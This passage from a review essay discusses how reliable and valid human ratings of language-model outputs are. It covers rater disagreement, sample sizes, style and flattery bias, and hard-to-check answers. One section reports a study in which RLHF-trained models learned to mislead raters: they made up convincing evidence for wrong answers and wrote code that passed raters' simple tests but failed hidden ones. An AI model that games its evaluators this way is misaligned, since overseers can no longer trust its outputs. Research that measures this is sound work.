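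The same study attributes 2.4% of the variation in labels to differences in how lenient physicians were and 15.8% to the criteria, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians barely changed the disagreement rate, so training everyone to be equally strict would probably achieve little. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the unexplained variation as noise in individual judgments, but their model has no term for the case itself, so this variation also includes differences between good and bad answers that every physician recognized. The 22.5% disagreement rate implies that disagreement within cases makes up only about 60% of all the variation.

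When clearer instructions remove a disagreement, they may have corrected a misunderstanding or simply imposed a decision. Kraus and Kroll describe a UCLA study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to get high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. But some apparent differences in values are really differences in vocabulary. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. In such cases the instructions need to change. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that some raters have no stable preference to report.

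### Whether disagreement follows groups of raters

Systematic differences between groups suggest that people are applying different standards, because there is no obvious reason for carelessness to vary with age or ethnicity. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studied such differences with 123 raters in the United States, balanced as far as possible across age and ethnic groups. All of them answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A second set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the United States and India.

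The researchers excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called conversations safe in just over 60% of ratings and unsafe in 33%, and were unsure in 6%. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) modelled the ratings from both sets and found that ethnicity, gender and age interacted with each other and with the content of the conversation. Comparing men with women, or one ethnic group with another, can therefore miss differences that appear only in a narrower group or on certain topics.

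Comparisons of agreement within groups also depend on the measure. In the set of 350, a standard reliability measure showed significantly more agreement among Latine raters than within other ethnic groups. White raters agreed most when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular label.

Safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. With 104 raters per conversation, random slips would rarely change the majority, and they would not explain why most of the differences went one way. The experts, who also write rating guidelines, were probably applying a stricter standard or noticing violations that ordinary users miss, but the votes do not show which.

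Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring rule, which counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about it. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" 2% of the time would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. The study is good evidence that three or five people cannot represent everyone's view of safety, but it does not show that every minority label is a considered opinion.

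### Why raters prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

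The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. To check the list, three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
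| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request. A disagreement about the paracetamol pair would belong in the last row.

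Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples are convincing, but their percentages are weaker evidence because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. They also did not report how often answers differed in length or format when raters agreed. If most pairs that raters agreed on also differ in length, a difference in length does not explain a disagreement.

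The frequency of disagreement also cannot show whether raters made errors or really disagreed. If every pair had one better answer and four raters each found it 88% of the time, at least one would choose the other answer on about 40% of pairs. Pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite answers are stronger evidence of real disagreement, and they made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Careless mistakes are less likely to produce strong preferences on both sides, although a rater who misses a factual error can also be confident.

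### Keeping the distribution of labels

A researcher who wants to preserve disagreement can keep the share of raters who chose each label, and scoring models against those shares can change which model looks best. Suppose 60% of raters call an answer harmful. One model gives "harmful" a probability of 60%, and another gives it 100%. Both count as correct when scored against the majority label. If the researcher instead adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares for "harmful" and "not harmful", the first model scores 0 and the second 0.8, where lower is better. Plank found that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against a single correct label.

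A distribution of ratings also includes the raters' mistakes. If seven of ten laypeople prefer the paracetamol answer with the wrong dose, a model that matches them perfectly will favour that answer 70% of the time. Researchers therefore need to remove known errors before using the distribution as a target.

For reward models, keeping every label is only a partial solution. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one number, so it predicts an even split both when raters are indifferent and when half strongly prefer each answer. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so the difference between two rewards also has a distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference.

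If the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts ties 68% of the time and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts ties only 20% of the time and strong preferences 45% of the time, split evenly between the two answers. A developer could remove such divisive pairs from the training data or treat them separately.

On MultiPref, the new model predicted individual raters' choices about as well as a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at finding pairs with strong disagreement. Given one such pair and one other pair, it picked out the one with strong disagreement 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. That is still too inaccurate to decide how to handle any single pair.

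LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which raters' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge favoured the model that answered in 68% of cases and the one that refused in 18%. A developer who chose a cautious policy would therefore lose points on questions that divide people. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such items from general tests of ability. Reporting them separately would be better, because removing them hides how models behave on contested requests.

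### How many raters an item needs

When differences between raters are noise, averaging more ratings makes the result more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of a single one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula holds because averaging k ratings divides the variance of the random errors by k and leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and the average of ten has 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. The first few raters add the most, and going from ten to twenty raises reliability only to 0.90.

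Researchers can also use the formula to plan a study. *PainterBench* (2026), which asks people to rate the creativity of drawings by language models, aimed for a reliability of 0.75. This requires 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, or seven if r is 0.3. Because a pilot of only 30 drawings can easily overestimate reliability, the researchers used the low end of their estimate of r and chose twelve raters. The expected reliability for creativity was 0.85, or 0.76 if the low estimate was correct.

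Adding raters does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose 20% of the variation in single ratings comes from the quality of the answers, 10% from a preference for polished answers that all raters share, and 70% from individual noise. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.3, because the shared preference counts as part of the true score. Averaging ten raters increases reliability to 0.81, but quality accounts for only 54% of the variation in the average. That share cannot exceed 67%, however many raters are added.

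The formula also treats sincere differences of opinion as noise. Ten raters may give a reliable average but only a rough idea of how divided people are. If 60% of people would call an answer harmful, the share in a random sample has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters, 13 with fifteen and 5 with a hundred. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels became stable at about 15 workers per sentence. But their supporting graph combines the labels from 30 sentences, so the distribution for any one sentence was probably less certain.

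### More items or more raters

A fixed budget forces a choice between rating more items and collecting more ratings of each. If the goal is an average score, such as how good a model's answers are overall, more items are better. With N items and K raters per item, and with independent errors, the variance of the average is

(variance between items) / N + (variance of rater error) / (N × K)

Because the budget fixes N × K, adding raters per item increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, rating 1,000 items once each gives a standard error about half as large as rating 100 items ten times each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. System rankings were more consistent across studies when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated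 twice.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines how the choice between rating more items and using more raters per item changes when models are compared against the full range of human labels. The researchers used label distributions fitted to real datasets to simulate two models, one that matched the distribution of human labels and one with some added noise. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked whether a statistical test could detect the worse model.

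For one level of noise, the table shows the smallest budget that worked and the number of raters that gave the clearest result with that budget. Accuracy compares majority labels, and distance adds up the differences between label shares, as in the earlier example.

| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Distance: total ratings | Distance: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
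| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When models are compared by accuracy, rating more items usually works better than collecting more ratings per item, because a majority vote also cancels much of the worse model's noise. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item, but only 41% of the time with 100. When models are compared by distance, more raters per item work better, because distance also uses the minority labels. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that up to 100 ratings per item could make better use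 of a fixed budget.

These results are less practical than they look. With a budget of 500 ratings, using 80 raters per item leaves enough for only six conversations, and with a budget of 250, using 240 raters per item leaves enough for one tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation that adds the same amount of noise to the worse model on every item. But a real model may fail on medical questions and do well on everything else, and six conversations would probably not reveal that. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings because, they say, their laboratory could not afford to.

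The best number of raters also depends on the statistical goal. With the distance metric on the DICES data, 80 raters gave the strongest evidence that one model was better, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval for the size of the difference. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that researchers often need more than ten raters per item for reliable results. That advice is reasonable for measuring how opinions vary, but too general for tests that only compare average quality or majority labels.

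The simulations also treated ratings of different items as independent. But one person usually rates many items, and a harsh rater lowers the scores of all of them, so a thousand ratings from ten people contain less information than a thousand from two hundred. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real raters along with their habits. For toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the best number of raters for one distance measure rose from 40 to 100.

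A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most items and many ratings for a random subset. The large set gives a precise average, and the subset shows how reliable single ratings are and which items divide people. Plank urges researchers to publish each rater's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset.

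## Whether ratings measure what they are supposed to measure

An average rating can be reliable and still measure polish instead of quality, so researchers test validity separately, in three main ways. They can compare ratings with an outside outcome, such as whether a forecast came true. They can also change a feature that should not matter, such as tone. Suppose an answer gives the wrong dose of paracetamol, and someone rewrites it in a more confident tone without correcting the dose. If raters then find fewer factual errors, their labels partly measure tone. Finally, researchers can ask equivalent questions, such as the same item in different words, and check whether the ratings match.

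Comparing ratings with an outside outcome gives the best evidence of whether they measure what they should, but such an outcome seldom exists. The other tests need no answer key, though someone still has to decide which features should not affect the ratings and which questions are equivalent.

### Confident answers hide errors

An early demonstration came from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition or a refusal to answer. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, marking errors could not influence anyone's overall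 score.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and changes to information the user had supplied lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of the texts.

Raters may care more about facts than the low weight suggests. Checking facts takes knowledge and time, so the people who gave overall scores may have missed the errors. The people who marked errors also agreed less about facts (an AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94), and mistakes in their labels would lead to an underestimate of the effect of factual errors. Either way, a high overall score is weak evidence that a text is accurate.

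Carelessness explains little of this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched output below the one it was paired with over 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched outputs, although neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression and let it affect their other judgments, which psychologists call the halo effect. Raters may therefore not judge each criterion separately, even when a rubric lists them separately.

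In a second experiment, the authors gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Another group of raters confirmed that the style of the 1,500 new outputs had changed as intended. Because the instructions might also have changed the number of real errors, the authors themselves labelled 300 examples for each kind of error.

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the authors did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The authors found fewer in cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models had to sound uncertain.

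Hosking and colleagues' labels are also human ratings, made by people who had a hypothesis and could recognize the tone of each answer. The researchers accept that these labels are not strictly unbiased, and judges unaware of the hypothesis would have made the result stronger.

Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, so training on them could make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

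### Length, formatting and flattery

Public votes show similar patterns on a larger scale. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. They measured each answer's formatting, length and vocabulary as the voter saw it. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the models and other formatting. In an even contest, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

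Long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, which makes the effects of length and formatting hard to separate. Controlling for length and vocabulary reduced the effect of bold text to 11%. Length added 8%, and a more varied vocabulary added 17%. The effect of bold text was 3% when the user had sent several messages before voting, compared with 16% after a single message. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they know more about a model, but users who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop.

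Voters can also favor an answer for citations that don't support its claims. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. They used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in roughly 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations predicted a win almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This is worrying, but it is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

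Experiments that change one feature at a time are better evidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. The majority chose the flattering version only about half the time, while LLM judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. Lists were probably an exception, since reward models strongly favoured them and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

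The flattery in these pairs was crude, with praise for the user's "insightful question", and may have put some people off. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average and trusted the model more, although the answers worsened their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

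More flattery does not always earn a higher rating. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies to people in personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when they became sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a chatbot designed to be objective scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But the version with no special instructions had the highest average satisfaction and trust.

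People may therefore dislike coldness more than they like flattery, and a study that compares flattering replies only with blunt ones would overstate how much they like flattery. A preference for warmth belongs in a rating of user satisfaction, but not in a rating of how accurate advice is. Confusing the two can affect a released product, as it did with an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

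### Whether correcting for style works

Some leaderboards try to remove the influence of style statistically. They add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each feature, such as bold text:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + g × d))

Here d is how much more bold text answer A has, in standard deviations, and g is how strongly votes follow that difference. A 19% increase in the odds means g is 0.174, the natural logarithm of 1.19. If a model always uses one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals and wins 54.3% of its votes, the correction attributes its whole advantage to bold text and rates it equal to them.

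On Compar:IA, correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, a similar correction lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. To find the new order more plausible, a reader must already believe that GPT-5.3 is the better model.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests of ability that do not use votes. For 38 models, the original ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.703 after correction for formatting and to 0.635 after correction for all the features. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks in the study, but every difference could have been due to chance. The index lacked scores for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it could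 not be used to test the largest changes.

Correcting ratings for style may not help, because good models also organise their answers well. Removing the credit for clear headings therefore removes some credit for real quality too. Length has the same problem, since a longer answer may be more complete. *RSI Arena* (2026) had people compare ten models trained by AI agents and found that the correlation between answer length and rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 after style correction. Some bias may remain, or the better models may have written more, and ten models are too few to tell.

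Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both rankings. They also propose randomly showing voters the same answer with or without formatting, which would directly test whether formatting changes votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues used similar pairs, but a model that rewrites an answer to change one feature may change others too.

### Labels that express no preference

All this research assumes that raters have a preference, which style might distort. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that some ratings express no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave almost random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Amos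 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Even raters with stable preferences may interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, and the average of their ratings then combines answers to different questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues add a fourth check to the three consistency checks described earlier (delay, wording and order). They compare ratings of different items that involve the same value. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass all four checks. To detect this misreading, researchers have to interview raters or test whether groups with similar overall views respond differently to a particular item.

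Repeating items adds little to the cost of rating. In the paper's example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per person and adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats gives a less precise estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater makes the same choice on 15 of 20 repeated pairs, the 95% interval for their consistency runs from 51% to 91%, which barely excludes the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

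The researchers applied their ideas to two existing datasets. One was PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers judged what could have caused the difference in each of the 44 cases, including the greeting, where the same person had given identical content very different scores.

| Apparent cause | Answer being scored | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 | 25 |
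| Preference constructed on the spot | neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Confusion or careless reading | repetition of the user's own message | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Real but unsettled preference | agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

The raters did score inconsistently, but the explanations for why are guesses. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take such patterns as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to help assign those categories. PRISM's raters also usually scored replies from several models together, so a rater could reasonably give a greeting a higher score next to poor replies than next to good ones.

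In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The team found seven pairs of similar requests. A person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because the team considered one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the differences exceeded 30 points.

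When people scored the two requests in a pair differently, their individual changes shifted the average in one of those three pairs but largely cancelled out in another. The first pair contained two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average score was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, and one person gave them 100 and 0. The second pair asked how to look for security flaws in an app. The averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3), although 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, so some raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests.

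### Whether unstable choices are still useful

Defenders of current practice can reply that an unstable preference can still be informative. Someone who picks answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a Bradley–Terry model can learn that probability. Economists call this a random utility model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept it for many constructed preferences, but object that it does not separate weak preferences from no preference, or from choices that follow the wording or order of the answers.

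The objection is strongest when the irrelevant influence always pushes ratings in the same direction. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a view and pick A 80% of the time, while the other 40 have none. If those 40 choose at random, A still gets 68% of the choices, and the reward model learns the right order but a smaller gap in reward between the answers, 0.75 instead of 1.39. If the 40 instead pick the longer answer, and B is longer, A gets only 48% and the model learns the wrong order. Showing the two answers in random order keeps a habit of picking the first one from favoring either answer, but no equally simple step corrects for a habit of picking the longer one.

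Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent ratings push harm judgments in one direction. Language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the team calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters had ratios below 1. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

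The researchers then simulated panels of five raters that decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts flipped when only the consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be 11% and all 28 would be 18.7%, which suggests that the 18.6% figure combines the two. Leaving out the consistent raters also changed verdicts, as one would expect when many requests are close calls.

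Such a filter probably removes more than noise. One rater may consider every request about weapons unacceptable and score them all near 100. Another may give a question about the history of weapons 10 and a request for bomb instructions 90. The second rater has a coherent and more permissive view, but their scores vary more within the theme, so they count as less consistent under the formula. This could account for at least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

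Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, ethnicity, politics and other traits hardly predicted the ratio. The filter is therefore unlikely to exclude any one demographic group, but it could still exclude people who share a minority view, since they may come from different backgrounds. Fleisig and colleagues had already shown in experiments that removing too many unusual raters shifts the average away from what genuine raters think.

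Having lenient raters score the same requests again a month later would help to show whether their scores reflect a view or change at random. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so nobody can run this test on the existing data. Until someone runs it, the 13-point difference is a reason to investigate lenient raters rather than delete them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve reward models.

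### Comparing ratings with what happened

Forecasts can eventually be checked against real events, unlike most chatbot answers. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the reasons people wrote for their predictions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Rating these explanations was similar to rating a language model's answers, because raters judged written reasoning before anyone knew whether the conclusion was right.

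In the final season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. They did not see the probability that went with each explanation. The researchers later measured how much better each forecast was than the recent crowd's:

accuracy = (crowd's probability − outcome)² − (forecaster's probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If it happened, a forecaster who said 70% when the crowd said 60% scores 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

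Average ratings correlated at only 0.07 with accuracy. They correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.03). Raters correctly rewarded concrete facts and marked down vague generalities, but they gave these features the wrong weights. When the researchers considered all the features together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but raters barely penalized it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had the same weakness with assertive answers.

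Disagreement among the raters cannot explain the low correlation. Pairs of raters agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.33, but each explanation had about 11 ratings, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.85 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The averages therefore measured something fairly consistently, but it had little to do with accuracy.

Luck explains part of the result. A 10% forecast can be well judged and still score badly, because such events happen one time in ten, so no rating of the reasoning could closely predict single outcomes. Karvetski and colleagues also had a language model score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, then combined the scores using weights fitted to accuracy in earlier seasons. This composite score correlated with accuracy at 0.23, so the explanations contained information that the raters had missed or misused.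 The comparison favours the composite because the researchers fitted it to predict accuracy, while the raters applied a checklist.

Averaging over many forecasts reduces the role of luck. Among 141 people with at least ten rated explanations, human ratings correlated with the person's accuracy at 0.40, and the composite correlated at 0.50. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

Raters did better in a second study, whose questions resolved in 2025. They judged how helpful each of 42,809 explanations was for updating their own forecasts. Their average ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly higher than the composite's 0.16. The composite was still better at identifying accurate forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). Asking raters whether an explanation would help them revise a forecast may produce more valid ratings than asking whether it follows a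 checklist. But the two studies also had different forecasters, questions and ways of scoring accuracy, so only an experiment that gave both instructions to similar raters could confirm this.

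## Rating work that is hard for the rater to check

A rater can look up the dose of paracetamol in a minute, but checking a program may take an hour, and checking an answer about organic chemistry may require years of training. A rater who lacks the time or knowledge still has to give a label, so they rely on what is easy to see, such as fluent wording or a program that works on a simple example. Other raters see the same things, so agreement between raters can stay high while their accuracy falls.

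By 2021, people already had trouble judging even everyday text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues showed untrained people stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. The participants did no better than chance. Brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best, and participants often gave contradictory reasons for their choices.

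In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer found a similar weakness when raters judged a text's quality instead of guessing who wrote it. English teachers' ratings distinguished stories by people from stories by a language model, but ratings from crowdworkers who had passed strict qualification filters did not. The crowdworkers' ratings improved when they saw both kinds of story side by side.

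### Raters who approve wrong answers

Training on raters' judgments can make the problem worse, because it rewards a model for mistakes that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT.)

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases,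 but the correct label came from a much larger set, averaging 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained small models with three different rewards. For the stories, one reward model imitated people's earlier judgments of similar arguments, and another predicted votes from Arena. For the programs, the model earned a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table's last two columns cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

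| Task and reward | Rater errors before training | Rater errors after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but the share of their answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the first reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

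Lack of effort does not explain this. Raters earned $3 for a correct decision about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the statistical evidence for programs is weak (p = 0.049).

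The trained story model defended wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own test cases, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the students easily found the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

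The raters of programs also agreed with each other more than they agreed with the truth. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with other raters' and at 0.49 with the correct labels. If raters are interchangeable, the same reasoning that leads to the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between the truth and the average of k raters:

0.49 × √(k / (1 + 0.63 × (k − 1)))

Adding a second rater would raise the correlation from 0.49 to 0.54, but because raters share some mistakes, adding more could not raise it above 0.62.

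Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later cast doubt on the explanation for why the trained models became so misleading. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories off early during training. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that the remaining text was not enough to answer about 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the story at all. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but can hardly teach it to answer correctly.

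Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, using full stories, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text explains only part of the difference. The original team replied that truncation is common in practice and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

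The critics are right that the study provides little evidence about how much ordinary training misleads raters. It provides stronger evidence about the raters, since they had the story and still approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether raters would judge the better-trained model more accurately.

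### How far experts agree

Even experts often disagree about work in their own field. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations. For GDPval, another 2025 OpenAI test, professionals from 44 occupations compared work products, such as legal briefs and engineering designs, without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Two experts disagreed about 29% of the time, even though they spent more than an hour on each comparison on average.

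The two rates are not directly comparable, because the physicians judged one criterion at a time and the GDPval experts judged whole documents. Both are in the same range as the rates in the early preference data from less specialised raters. Experts may still be more accurate than those raters, since the experts were judging much harder work.

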